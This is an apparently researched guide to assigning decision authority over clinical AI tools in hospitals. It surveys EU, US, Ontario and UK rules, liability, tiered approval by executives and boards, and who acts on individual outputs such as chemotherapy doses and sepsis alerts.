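Naming a person on the record is not enough to exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the European data protection authorities' guidance, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and token involvement does not count. The EU's Court of Justice went further in its December 2023 SCHUFA ruling, which held that a German credit-scoring agency's production of a score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

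No court has applied that reasoning to a hospital bed, but if the bed manager nearly always follows the predictor's date, a lawyer could argue that the prediction is in effect the decision. The constructed agent's routine bookings probably have too small an effect for Article 22 to apply, but delaying a cancer follow-up by three months might have a large enough one.

### United States: rules for hospitals

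In the United States, the strictest rules on who decides mostly apply to insurers rather than hospitals. The main federal rule on hospitals' clinical AI, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, concerns discrimination. It covers "patient care decision support tools", a term that includes paper scoring charts as well as AI. Since May 2025, hospitals that receive federal funds have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

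This duty covers an alert that uses the patient's age, even if there is a sound clinical reason to include it. The rule doesn't name who must make the clinical decision, and a clinician's signature on each output would not show that the hospital had looked for bias. The related regulations require larger employers to appoint a Section 1557 coordinator, who is an obvious person to list in the matrix as responsible for looking for bias.

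Under an older and more exact rule in Medicare's conditions for hospitals, a hospital's utilisation review committee decides whether a Medicare or Medicaid patient's stay is medically necessary. One member may decide that it is not if the treating practitioner agrees or offers no view. Otherwise, at least two members must make that decision, and the committee must consult the practitioner first. The constructed predictor may flag a long stay for the committee, but it can't count as one of the two members.

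Some states now regulate clinicians' use of AI directly. Texas Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. Illinois banned AI therapy in August 2025. A licensed professional there must review and approve any treatment plan that AI drafts, and may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently. California makes human review optional for messages about a patient's clinical information that are written by generative AI. A hospital must include a disclaimer and a way to reach a human unless a licensed provider reads the message first.

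California also banned AI-only firing decisions in September 2026. A California hospital should therefore name a manager in its matrix who decides on dismissals, and should not fire anyone automatically because of a productivity score.

### United States: rules for insurers

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans that provide Medicare benefits. Before such a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or another suitable health professional with relevant expertise must review the case. The plan must base its decision on the individual's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. Federal guidance from February 2024 allows an algorithm to assist with the decision, but an algorithm's predicted length of stay cannot by itself justify ending payment for care after a hospital stay.

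California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or a licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may make those decisions, and they must consider the requesting provider's recommendation, the patient's history and the individual circumstances. Arizona's law, which took effect in mid-2026, requires the insurer's medical director to review each such denial individually and use independent judgment. Neither law allows a doctor to sign a batch of denials without opening the files.

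These duties apply to a hospital if it owns a health plan or reviews claims on a plan's behalf. In other hospitals, the row should name the insurer's reviewer as an outside decision-maker and also name the staff member who will challenge a refusal. Even if an insurer refuses to pay for another week in hospital, the treating doctor still decides whether the patient can safely leave.

### Ontario

Ontario's Regulated Health Professions Act makes communicating a diagnosis a controlled act. Only members of authorised professions may tell a patient that a disease or disorder is causing their symptoms, where the patient will foreseeably rely on the diagnosis. An AI system belongs to no profession, so it may not do this, however accurate it is. If an AI alert suggested sepsis, the nurse could tell the physician, but a physician or nurse practitioner would ordinarily be the one to tell the patient.

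The Act restricts communicating a diagnosis to a patient, which signing an internal report doesn't do. Watts and colleagues conclude that an AI scribe may write a diagnosis into a draft note, because the physician finalises the note and the software doesn't send it to the patient. A results portal that sends the same diagnosis directly to the patient is much riskier. The guide makes an exception for licensed medical device software when the hospital uses it as authorised. A hospital should take legal advice before relying on that exception, because the Act's general prohibition concerns who performs the restricted act.

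In an Ontario hospital's matrix, the patient decides whether an AI scribe may record a consultation. The province's physician regulator and privacy commissioner expect express consent before recording starts, and the patient must be able to refuse without getting worse care. A doctor cannot give that consent for a patient who is capable of deciding. The physician regulator also holds doctors ultimately accountable for their use of AI and expects them to review its output for accuracy.

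Ontario's Hospital Management Regulation separately requires a hospital's board to monitor the hospital's activities for compliance with the Public Hospitals Act, the regulations and the by-laws. Watts and colleagues argue that this duty covers AI, and they note that the main Canadian corporate statutes do not use the word "monitor". However, the regulation refers to compliance rather than to how well a tool works. If a hospital wrote its AI rules into its by-laws, the board would have to monitor compliance with them.

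Directors would not fulfil a duty to monitor by approving a policy once. They may rely in good faith on reports from management and professionals, but must understand the subject well enough to supervise it. Watts and colleagues also draw on two Delaware cases, which do not bind Ontario courts. In *Caremark*, the court found that directors breach their duty if they utterly fail to set up a reporting system, and in *Marchand*, the court applied this principle to risks central to an organisation's work.

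Since July 2026, Ontario law has required most hospitals to name a senior manager with authority over cybersecurity as their contact with the ministry, along with an alternate. The hospital must report a critical cyber incident within 72 hours of confirming it. An attack on an AI system could qualify, so the contact belongs in that system's row of the matrix.

### United Kingdom

The United Kingdom has no general AI statute like the EU's, and older rules assign many of these decisions to a person. Under the ionising radiation regulations of 2017, which cover Great Britain, only a registered health professional whom the employer has entitled may refer a patient for an X-ray or CT scan. The referrer must supply enough medical information for a practitioner to judge whether the scan is justified. The constructed follow-up agent can draft the request, but a doctor who approves forty drafts without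 reading them has done little more than sign them.

The NHS standard for deploying health software in England, DCB0160, requires a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered and suitably experienced clinician. That officer manages the software's clinical risk but does not make decisions about individual patients. The General Medical Council advises that doctors remain responsible for those decisions when they use AI. The advice doesn't cover who decides when two doctors disagree about an AI output.

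The UK replaced its version of GDPR Article 22 in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The new rules allow more automated decisions, with safeguards such as the right to human intervention, but keep tighter limits on decisions that use health data. Most hospital decisions about patients would fall under those limits if they were solely automated and had a significant effect.

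### Who carries the liability

None of these rules settles who is liable when a clinician follows or rejects an output and the patient is harmed. Watts and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, no Canadian court had apportioned liability for AI-related patient harm. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* also describes precedent as scarce.

Surgeons tend to think the clinician remains responsible as "captain of the ship", and the SAGES paper partly supports this. A surgeon can be negligent for following a recommendation that a reasonably prudent surgeon would have recognised as wrong, and courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software. In the constructed night-time case, a junior doctor trusted a low score over the phone and told a worried nurse to wait. If the patient collapsed, the score would probably be a weak defence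 for not examining him.

Rejecting the output may not be safe either. The paper cites a survey in which members of the public were no less likely to blame clinicians who had refused an AI's advice to depart from standard care. This is better evidence of how a jury might react than of what the law is. Watts and colleagues add that the standard of care may come to include using AI in some circumstances, in which case ignoring a good tool could become negligent.

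Others would spread the liability to hospitals and developers. Hospitals can be negligent if they deploy an unsuitable tool, keep using one that performs badly or fail to train staff. Developers can be liable for a defective design or for failing to warn of known limits, although a supply contract may leave the hospital to bear the cost. A patient would also have to prove that the AI's part in the decision caused the harm, which is difficult if the model's output cannot be explained and the vendor won't disclose how the model works. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, an American insurance case, the court ordered disclosure of documents about the algorithm's development.

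Solaiman and Malik (2024), in *Regulating algorithmic care in the European Union*, argued that liability law comes too late for patients because it applies only after they are harmed. They feared that the AI Act's risk classes could move power from doctors and patients to private companies. They also examined two EU directives. The Commission withdrew its proposal for the first, on AI liability, in 2025. The second, on defective products, treats software as a product and will apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under this directive, patients don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the question of whether the doctor was careless falls outside it.

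An attestation could make a clinician's position worse by documenting that they reviewed an output they had no time to check. A hospital can't move legal liability by changing a cell in its matrix, but it can check its vendor contracts and insurance against each row and avoid asking staff for signatures they cannot honestly give.

### The rules as matrix entries

A hospital needs only the rows for its own jurisdiction. The entries give the legal minimum.

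| Rule | Whom it binds | Entry in the matrix | Does a signature suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals using high-risk tools, from the dates above | Oversight: a trained person on every shift. Stop: someone who can suspend the tool at once | No. The person needs competence, training, authority and support |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Any organisation making significant decisions about people in the EU | Who decides: a person able to change the result, unless an exception applies | No. Token review leaves the decision automated |
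| Section 1557 | US hospitals and insurers with federal funding | Review: a named person checks each tool's inputs for protected traits | No. The duty is to find and reduce the risk |
| Medicare utilisation review | US hospitals | Who decides that a stay is unnecessary: one committee member if the treating practitioner agrees or offers no view, otherwise two | No. The committee must consult the practitioner first |
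| Texas SB 1188 | Practitioners in Texas | Who decides: the practitioner, who also informs the patient | No. They must review the records |
| California's firing ban | Employers in California | Who decides on dismissal: a named manager | Unsafe to assume so |
| Medicare Advantage rules and California's SB 1120 | Insurers, and hospitals reviewing claims for them | Who refuses care as unnecessary: a qualified clinician | No. They must consider the individual case |
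| Ontario's diagnosis rule | Anyone providing health care | Who tells the patient: a member of an authorised profession | No. That person must communicate it |
| Ontario's monitoring duty | Hospital boards | Informed: the board, through regular reports | No. Monitoring continues after approval |
| Great Britain's radiation regulations | Employers and health professionals | Who requests a scan: an entitled, registered professional. Who justifies it: the practitioner | No. The referrer must supply enough medical information |
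| UK data law on automated decisions | Any organisation making significant decisions about people | Who decides: a person with a meaningful part in the decision, unless the law allows automation | No. The involvement must be meaningful |

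## Who approves an AI tool: clinicians, executives and the board

The law seldom specifies who in a hospital decides whether to deploy an AI tool, so hospitals have to specify this in their own rules. Watts and colleagues propose a scheme for Ontario in which the approver's seniority rises with the deployment tier, from a single executive at tier 1 to the governing board at tier 4.

### Approval by tier

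| Deployment tier | Who advises or endorses | Who approves | Routine report to the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI committee recommends | Chief information or technology officer | Once a year |
| 2, operational | AI committee recommends; chief finance officer concurs | Chief information or technology officer | Twice a year |
| 2, clinical | AI committee recommends; senior medical officer endorses | Chief executive | Twice a year |
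| 3 | AI committee recommends; senior medical officer endorses; privacy officer and lawyer review | Chief executive | Twice a year |
| 4 | AI committee recommends to the chief executive, who takes the tool to a board committee | The board, by resolution, before deployment | Twice a year, against each condition of the resolution |

Watts and colleagues want hospitals to adopt tier 1 tools promptly, which is probably why a single executive can approve them. Any system that processes personal health information also needs a privacy impact assessment, whatever its tier. The hypothetical discharge-date predictor reads patient records, so it would need one before the bed office could use it.

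The operational route at tier 2 is a weak independent check. The chief information officer, who receives the AI committee's recommendation, also chairs the committee, and the chief finance officer, who has to concur, is a member. A tool that both of them like would meet little resistance from outside the committee. The clinical route is stricter because the chief executive, who approves the tool, is not listed as a member. The deterioration alert in the constructed example would take the clinical route.

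The AI committee's terms of reference contradict themselves. They call it the hospital's central management-level decision body for AI and give it approval functions, but they also state that it does not approve deployments. A hospital copying the terms should delete the description of the committee as a decision body and its approval functions, because in the rest of the scheme a named executive gives every approval below the board. The committee has at least eleven members, and if they all voted to approve a tool that later failed, it would be hard to say who was accountable.

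At tier 3, the privacy officer and the hospital's lawyer must review the tool, but neither can veto it. A hospital should write down what happens if one of them objects. The simplest rule is that the chief executive may go ahead but must answer the objection in the approval record.

At tier 4, the chief executive takes the committee's recommendation to the board committee responsible for that kind of AI, and the full board then votes. The board can attach conditions, and management must report twice a year on whether the hospital is meeting each one. If a tier 4 tool is already running without a board resolution, management must tell the board immediately.

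A few uses need board approval and a legal review whatever their tier. They include software that infers people's emotions without their express consent and software that uses biometric data to sort people by sensitive characteristics. For example, a staff-rota tool would normally be in tier 1, but it would need both if it also inferred nurses' moods from their voices without their express consent.

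### When the senior medical officer refuses

The senior medical officer works for the chief executive, which makes it awkward to refuse a tool the chief executive wants. Watts and colleagues therefore add a safeguard at tier 3. If the senior medical officer declines to endorse a tool, the chief executive may not approve it unless the board's quality committee endorses it.

Suppose a hospital wants software that reads chest X-rays overnight, and the senior medical officer declines to approve it because the vendor tested it on very few patients over eighty. The chief executive can drop the tool, ask for more testing, or take the disagreement to the quality committee. The chief executive can approve the tool only if the committee endorses it, but doesn't have to. Management records the medical officer's refusal and its outcome in the next report to the board.

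This is an exception to the quality committee's usual role. Watts and colleagues describe that role as oversight and leave approval of individual clinical tools to management. An exception makes sense here because the committee doesn't report to the chief executive. The drawback is that the committee will later monitor a tool it helped approve.

The rule also has two gaps. First, it appears in the guide's explanation of the tiers but not in the sample policy's approval clause, although the policy's reporting template has a place to log refusals. A hospital that adopted only the policy would have no written way to resolve the disagreement. Second, the rule does not cover tier 2, where the senior medical officer must endorse every clinical tool and the guide provides no way to override a refusal. As written, the senior medical officer could block the constructed alert permanently, while the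 quality committee could overturn the refusal of a riskier tier 3 tool. This is probably a drafting oversight, and a hospital can fix it by applying the rule to both tiers.

The hospital's doctors are represented separately by the medical advisory committee, which is made up of department chiefs and elected doctors. The committee can give its views on a proposed clinical tool but cannot veto it. Its chair, the chief of staff, can take a serious objection straight to the board, even if the senior medical officer has endorsed the tool.

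### Validation, the safety case and recusal

The sample policy requires someone independent of both the vendor and hospital management to validate the performance and safety of a tier 3 or tier 4 tool before anyone approves it. The hospital must repeat the validation at set points afterwards. The independence requirement rules out relying on the vendor's figures, and seems to rule out a test run by the hospital's data team if that team reports to management.

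Many hospitals would find it difficult to validate AI tools locally. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, cites research in which 61% of US hospitals that use AI had tested their models' accuracy locally and only 44% had used their own data to check for bias. Nearly two-thirds of US hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and small hospitals may lack the expertise for an independent audit. Palmieri and colleagues think it would be more rational to do much of this work once for all hospitals, as licensing agencies do for doctors. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) proposed a network of private assurance laboratories to do this, but the Trump administration opposes the idea. Until something like it exists, a small hospital could share a validator with neighbouring hospitals if their patients are similar.

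Tier 3 and tier 4 tools also need a one-page safety case, which lists the main risks and the mitigation that the hospital relies on for each. The length is sensible, because a director is much more likely to read one page than forty. But a list of mitigations doesn't show that any of them work, so a third column for evidence is worth adding. The constructed follow-up agent's page might include these rows:

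| Main risk | Mitigation | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drafts an order for a test that the patient has refused | A clinician confirms every test | In a trial with 50 planted refusals, how many the clinicians caught |
| The agent books the wrong clinic and nobody reads the result | A clerk receives a daily list of unopened results | Whether the list included every result left unopened during the trial |
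| The vendor changes the model | The contract requires notice, and the hospital retests | The signed clause, and a test plan with a named owner |

If the clinicians caught only 30 of the 50 planted refusals, the board would know that the first mitigation was weak, which the two-column version would not have shown.

The sample policy treats any relationship with an AI vendor as a conflict of interest. Directors, senior leaders and members of the medical advisory committee must disclose such relationships every year, and anyone who discloses one must withdraw from all governance decisions about that vendor. The secretary records these withdrawals in the minutes. Members of the AI committee must also disclose any financial interest in, or advisory role with, a vendor whose product is under review.

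A recusal can leave a cell of the matrix empty. If the senior medical officer advises the company that makes the alert, someone else has to endorse it. The deputy may be a poor choice because the deputy reports to the senior medical officer. The chief of staff would be more independent. The matrix should name the substitute in advance so that nobody can pick a sympathetic one later.

Recusal also works less well when the hospital itself has a stake in the product. WellSpan Health, a nine-hospital American system, develops AI tools with its partners, according to *Avoiding Missteps*, the American Hospital Association's account of a conference panel. A hospital in that position cannot recuse all its executives, so the independent validation matters more.

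### Who approves tools in practice

Health systems differ in who makes the final decision about an AI tool. *AI Governance in Health Systems*, by Parker, Economou and Silcox, drew on a working group of six American systems and interviews with others. In some systems, whoever paid for the tool decided. In others, a central review group or the executives did. If executives wanted a tool that the reviewers had advised against, they could tell the reviewers to find ways of reducing the risks. Such a group influences how the hospital uses a tool but may not be able to block it.

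The committee at Michigan Medicine has more power than the one in the Osler scheme. Sponsors should get its endorsement before a tool enters any clinical or operational workflow, or before they ask the IT department for resources. Representatives of at least six of the nine voting units must be present, and everyone who votes must agree, so any voter can block a tool. The charter's two outcomes are "endorse" and "defer", so a tool that isn't endorsed can presumably be considered again.

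The committee's vote must be unanimous only among the units present, and up to three of the nine can be absent. The nine include nursing informatics, ethics, and quality. The ethics representative could block a tool by attending and objecting, but the others could endorse it in the representative's absence. Lawyers and compliance staff attend as guests, without a vote. The committee reports to an IT operations committee for money and staff, and the charter has no step for the governing board to approve a tool. The committee's six-month background test is thorough, but it would probably not count as independent validation under the Osler policy.

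NHS policies tend to start from data protection. At the Doncaster trust, the information governance and cyber group approved the AI policy in April 2026. The data protection officer reviews and approves the privacy assessment, and the board's audit and risk committee is responsible for staff compliance with the policy. The clinical safety officer assesses clinical risks, monitors performance and investigates incidents. The procurement rules that Underwood and Beech set out require consultation with the clinical safety officer, but not the officer's agreement.

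The NHS standard DCB0160 calls for a hazard log and a clinical safety case report, which is longer than Osler's single page. Together they should give an approver a usable record of the safety officer's work. The weakness at Doncaster is the link between this safety work and the authorisation of AI requests. The information governance and IT teams authorise those requests, and an alert with excellent data security but poor accuracy could satisfy them while the safety officer was still worried. The trust could fix this by adding a line to its matrix stating that no clinical tool goes live until the clinical safety officer has signed the safety case.

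North East and North Cumbria ICB plans and pays for services rather than running wards. Under its policy, any new AI system that uses personal data needs approval from the data protection officer, the senior information risk owner and the head of IT or cyber security. None of them has to be a clinician, but staff must consult a clinical safety officer when they buy a tool. Any AI system that could harm patients must comply with DCB0160, and the system's owner must identify and reduce its risks for as long as the organisation uses it. A research and data subcommittee makes the final decision on AI and can refuse a model that breaks the policy. The organisation reviewed the policy in June 2026 and did not change it.

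Committees sometimes reject AI tools. CommonSpirit Health, which has 150 hospitals, was renegotiating its contract with an AI scribe vendor when its 25-member data governance committee turned the vendor away because it could not meet the system's requirements on the use of patient data. The committee has rejected 17 proposed uses, and the system has 260 active AI tools, according to the AHA account. These figures don't show how strict the committee is, because sponsors may withdraw weak proposals before a vote. The scribe case is more informative because the vendor already had a contract. A hospital can do the same by treating each renewal as a new deployment decision.

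Intermountain Health, with 33 hospitals, has no separate AI committee. Its chief executive, Rob Allen, wrote oversight of AI into the charter of every existing board committee. Management teams approve or reject tools in their own areas and aim to decide within 30 days of the original idea.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs is a federal agency, so the federal government sets the rules for its hospitals, rather than a hospital board. Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI is presumed to be "high-impact" if an agency uses it for patient diagnosis, risk assessment or treatment. The agency must test such a tool and complete an impact assessment before using it. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing tools comply or stop using them, although an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular tool, with written reasons. The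 constructed alert scores patients' risk, so the presumption would apply to it.

In January 2026, the department's inspector general published a preliminary warning about AI chat tools that officials had authorised for clinical use. The officials had worked through an informal collaboration and had not coordinated with the department's National Center for Patient Safety, even though the department had a chief AI officer and a national set of rules. The inspector general also found no formal mechanism for identifying, tracking and resolving the risks of generative AI. A matrix row listing who must advise before approval would have made the omission of the patient safety experts easy to see.

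### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask of boards

The Joint Commission is the main accreditor of American hospitals. On 17 September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published guidance on the responsible use of AI, which CHAI (2025) presented as the first part of their joint work. The guidance asks hospitals to keep their boards informed. Palmieri and colleagues summarise this as a duty to report AI activities and adverse events to the governing board. *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, describes a governance structure that keeps the board aware of how the hospital uses AI tools, their results and their possible drawbacks. Neither summary includes a duty for the board to approve individual tools.

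The guidance is voluntary, and as of December 2025 the Joint Commission had not made it part of accreditation, which hospitals need to bill insurers. Palmieri and colleagues still expect it to affect liability, because judges partly rely on guidance from reputable organisations when they decide what counts as reasonable care. If so, a hospital whose board had never received a report on AI would find it harder to defend its governance.

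CHAI released a more detailed series of governance playbooks on 27 May 2026. They directly informed a new Joint Commission certification, according to CHAI's *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026). The playbooks cover eight subjects, including AI policy, organisational structure, risk assessment and the management of outside suppliers. Slides from CHCANYS, an association of community health centres in New York State, outline the playbook on structure. It covers most parts of a decision-authority matrix, including decision rights and escalation paths. Its suggested steps for a hospital are to appoint someone to lead AI governance, then form a committee, create an intake process, and define how staff escalate and override decisions.

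The Joint Commission launched the voluntary certification in June. It covers a hospital's arrangements in five areas, including governance. Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification* states that the programme does not certify individual AI products, so a certified hospital still has to decide whether each tool is good enough. Published descriptions of the playbooks and the certification do not mention board approval of individual tools. A hospital that follows the Osler rule for tier 4 is therefore probably doing more than the Joint Commission asks.

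### Whether the board should vote on single tools

The case for board approval depends partly on how many tools would go to the board. Suppose a hospital has 60 AI tools: 35 in tier 1, 17 in tier 2 (all clinical), 6 in tier 3 and 2 in tier 4. The board meets for three hours every two months, or 18 hours a year, and spends half an hour on each tool it reviews.

| Constructed rule | Chief information officer | Chief executive | Board | Board time | Share of the board's year |
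|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board approves tier 4 (the Osler rule) | 35 tools | 23 tools | 2 tools | 1 hour | 6% |
| Board approves tiers 3 and 4 | 35 tools | 17 tools | 8 tools | 4 hours | 22% |
| Board approves tiers 2, 3 and 4 | 35 tools | None | 25 tools | 12.5 hours | 69% |

The board has enough time to follow the Osler rule. Most of the work on clinical tools falls to the chief executive, who approves 23 of them, and the senior medical officer, who must endorse the same 23. Eight tools need independent validation and a safety case. If the board approved every clinical tool, it would have less than a third of its time left for finances, staffing, buildings and the rest of the hospital's care.

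Supporters of board approval can argue that some tools raise a question of risk appetite, which is how much and what kind of risk an organisation will accept to achieve its aims. Watts and colleagues assign only a few decisions to the board, and one is the risk appetite for the highest-risk deployments. The agent in the constructed example would book appointments without a person checking each one. Whether the hospital should accept the occasional lost patient in exchange for shorter waits is only partly a technical question, and a chief executive under pressure to cut waiting times has a reason to accept more risk.

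Public accountability is another argument for a board vote. A resolution is dated, the discussion is recorded, and directors can be asked about it later, while an executive's approval may leave only an entry in the inventory. Patients of a public hospital might reasonably expect its directors to have discussed an AI agent before it began to act on their records.

But this argument doesn't fit the Osler tiers well. The laser device for brain surgery is in tier 3, so the directors would never vote on it, no matter how serious the risk to the patient.

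The main objection to board approval is that directors may be unable to judge whether a validation study is sound, and a vote on evidence they do not understand adds little protection. Watts and colleagues reply that a board needs fluency in AI rather than expertise. They cite survey evidence linking three or more AI-literate directors with stronger oversight, though well-run boards may be more likely to recruit such people. Where a board lacks the knowledge, they suggest an outside adviser who reports directly to the relevant board committee. That would help, provided the adviser has no ties to the vendor.

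Delay is a more practical problem. If the board meets every two months, a proposal that arrives at a random time waits a month on average, which would use up Intermountain's entire 30-day target. If the board also had to approve every material change to the two tier 4 tools, and each vendor made one every quarter, it would hold eight more votes a year, for a total of ten votes and five hours, or 28% of its time. The hospital might put off a useful safety fix because the next meeting was six weeks away.

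A board vote can also blur responsibility. A board normally holds the chief executive to account for how the hospital runs. If the board has approved the agent, the chief executive can reply that the directors saw the same safety case and agreed. The board then has a reason to play down problems with its own decision. Manatt Health's *AI Governance Starts in the Boardroom* advises boards to exercise oversight and clarify their relationship with management while preserving the proper role of each. Intermountain's arrangement keeps the two roles separate, and the American guidance is compatible with it.

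These objections are strong against a rule that sends every clinical tool, or every update, to the board. They are weaker against a vote on how far an agent may act alone, because directors can understand that question without reading the validation data in detail. The most workable arrangement is for the board to approve limits and for management to approve changes within them. For the constructed agent, a resolution could read:

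- The agent may book routine appointments in five named clinics.
- It may draft orders for tests, but a clinician must confirm each one.
- The chief executive may approve model updates after a local retest, and may add up to three more clinics.
- The agent must return to the board before it places any order by itself.

Under this resolution, the chief executive would approve a quarterly update within days. The board would keep the decision about autonomy as a reserved matter, and the chief executive would remain answerable for running the agent within its limits.

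Management would still have some control over what reaches the board, because it grades the tools. An agent placed in tier 3 by mistake, or to avoid a vote, would go to the chief executive instead of the board. The Osler template for the twice-yearly report lists every tier 3 tool that the chief executive has approved, with the date and the reasons. Directors can then ask what each tool does without a person's confirmation, and why it is not in tier 4.

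## Who decides for the individual patient

After a hospital approves a tool, someone must still decide what to do with each output. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, by Pan, Liu and Liu, describes a way to assign those decisions. The method was designed for physicians and generative AI, but a hospital can apply most of it to nurses and other tools.

### Giving each task a tier

In this method, the hospital first splits a workflow into separate tasks, such as summarising a record or recommending a treatment. It then assigns each task a tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much the task depends on a physician's knowledge of the context. Next, it applies four verification triggers, which can move the task to a stricter level of review. Finally, it specifies who may act on the output, who must supervise or attest, and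 when a second person reviews the case.

| Task tier | Example task | What the AI may do | What the clinician must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, reserved to the physician | Setting a chemotherapy dose | Offer information or options | Make the judgment and attest to it, with a second review if the case is high-stakes or contested |
| 1, assistive | Summarising earlier laboratory results | Extract and summarise | Check the sources, dates and omissions |
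| 2, supervised analysis | Flagging a drug dose that may be too high for weak kidneys | Flag the concern and draft options | Check the history and laboratory trends, then accept, change or reject the output |
| 3, conditionally delegated | Scheduling follow-up under a protocol | Start steps that the hospital has defined in advance | Take over if the case falls outside the protocol |

The tier numbers are easy to misread because task tiers rise with the AI's freedom, from least at 0 to most at 3, whereas deployment tiers rise with risk. The constructed follow-up agent, for example, is a deployment tier 4 tool that does some task tier 3 work. A matrix should have "task" or "deployment" beside every tier number.

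The four triggers are:

- **Severity:** how badly a wrong recommendation could harm the patient.
- **Irreversibility and time pressure:** whether anyone could undo the action, and how soon someone must act.
- **Uncertainty or conflict:** whether the model is unsure, its sources are weak, or the clinician disagrees with it.
- **Equity:** whether bias could plausibly distort the recommendation.

The equity trigger needs the most preparation, because a doctor can't tell from one patient that a tool underestimates risk in a group. For example, pulse oximeters can overestimate oxygen levels in people with darker skin, so an alert that relies on them may underestimate those patients' risk. The hospital has to look for such errors in its own validation results and decide in advance where the trigger applies. The trigger then calls for a closer look at the patient, but does not justify different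 treatment.

A task's tier can also change with the patient. Booking a routine check-up belongs in tier 3 while the patient is stable, but moves to a stricter tier if an abnormal result arrives or some data are missing.

The rule for second reviews is too broad to use as written, because any one of the four triggers can justify a review and almost every patient in intensive care would meet at least one. Say a hospital makes 200 AI-supported decisions a day, and each trigger applies to a fifth of them, independently of the others. At least one trigger would apply to 118 decisions, and two or more would apply to 36. At ten minutes each, second reviews would take nearly 20 hours a day if one trigger were enough, and 6 hours if two were required. Triggers tend to cluster in the sickest patients, so the real difference would be smaller. A hospital could require two triggers, or one if it is extreme,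 such as a possible death.

The method is a conceptual proposal. Pan, Liu and Liu drew it from existing literature without a formal expert consensus process, and there is no trial evidence of its effect on patients or clinicians' workload. They recommend starting with small pilots.

### A chemotherapy dose as a row of the matrix

In one of the framework's cases, a generative AI system drafts a chemotherapy dose for a cancer patient whose kidney function is declining. The dose looks plausible but may not reflect the hospital's protocol, a recent dose change or the trend in the blood tests. The framework puts the decision in tier 0 and recommends a focused review with colleagues such as pharmacists and nurses. The row below is an invented example of how a hospital could divide the work.

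| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the AI may do | Draft a dose and show the test results it used. It has no way to place the order |
| Who decides | The oncologist |
| What the oncologist checks | The aim of treatment, side effects so far, recent dose changes, and the trend in kidney function |
| What the pharmacist checks | The calculation, using the latest test results, and the local protocol |
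| When a second oncologist must review | The dose departs from the protocol, kidney function is changing quickly, or the pharmacist disagrees |
| What the record contains | The AI's draft, the final dose, each person's check, and the oncologist's reason in their own words |

Carboplatin, a common chemotherapy drug, shows why the pharmacist needs the latest results. The usual formula adds 25 to the patient's kidney filtration rate and multiplies the sum by a target exposure. With a target of 5, a filtration rate of 80 millilitres a minute gives a dose of 525 milligrams, and a rate of 50 gives 375. If the rate had fallen from 80 to 50 since last month and the AI used the old figure, its dose would be 40% too high. The arithmetic would be correct, so a reviewer would find the error only by checking the date of the blood test.

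Under the framework, the physician keeps the final decision even after hearing from colleagues. The constructed row adds a safeguard by letting the pharmacist hold the drug until the second oncologist has reviewed the dose. Delaying chemotherapy by a few hours is usually safe, but nobody can take the drug back once it is in the patient's blood.

The recorded reason matters most when the oncologist changes the draft or accepts it despite a warning. The framework recommends designing the form so that clinicians give specific clinical reasons instead of a stock phrase. A later reviewer learns much more from "Reduced because filtration fell from 80 to 50 in three weeks" than from "AI output reviewed". Such attestations may or may not improve the decision itself.

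### When a nurse and an alert disagree

On a ward at night, a nurse is usually the first person to judge an alert. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in a Nevada emergency department where an AI system flagged sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told another nurse, Adam Hart, to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw that the woman had a dialysis catheter, warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused. A physician overheard the argument and changed the treatment.

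This is Hart's account, and the hospital would not comment. If it is accurate, the patient was lucky that a physician was close enough to hear. Under the protocol, the warning became a treatment order, and Hart had no agreed way to challenge it. A matrix can avoid this by stating that an alert may require someone to examine a patient but not to start treatment.

Staff also need to know whether a protocol is compulsory. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that Melissa Beebe, a nurse at UC Davis, drew a patient's blood after a sepsis alert although she thought the test was unnecessary. The test came back negative, which doesn't prove it was a mistake. Beebe said she needed a physician's approval to override the alert and could be disciplined if she was wrong. UC Davis replied that such protocols are recommended but not required, and that it disciplines nurses for an override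 only if the override blatantly breaches standards of care. Beebe had therefore acted on a stricter rule than the one the hospital described.

The constructed deterioration alert could have these rules at 3 a.m.:

| Situation | What the nurse may do alone | What the doctor must do |
|---|---|---|
| High score, nurse worried | Repeat the observations, start oxygen under the ward's standing orders, and call the doctor | Come within 15 minutes |
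| High score, nurse not worried | Examine the patient within 15 minutes, record why the score looks wrong, and repeat the observations in an hour | Come if the next score is also high |
| Low score, nurse worried | The same as for a high score | Come within 15 minutes. The low score is not a reason to wait |
| No score because the system is down | Use routine observations and their own judgment | Come within 15 minutes if the nurse is worried |

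Either a high score or a worried nurse is enough to get the patient examined. This rule deliberately errs toward examination because a missed deterioration can kill, while an unnecessary examination takes only a few minutes. Some evidence supports trusting the nurse's concern. UC Davis tried a wearable sensor on a cancer ward for about a year and dropped it because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe said nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. This was one pilot of one device, so it doesn't show that nurses outperform alerts in general.

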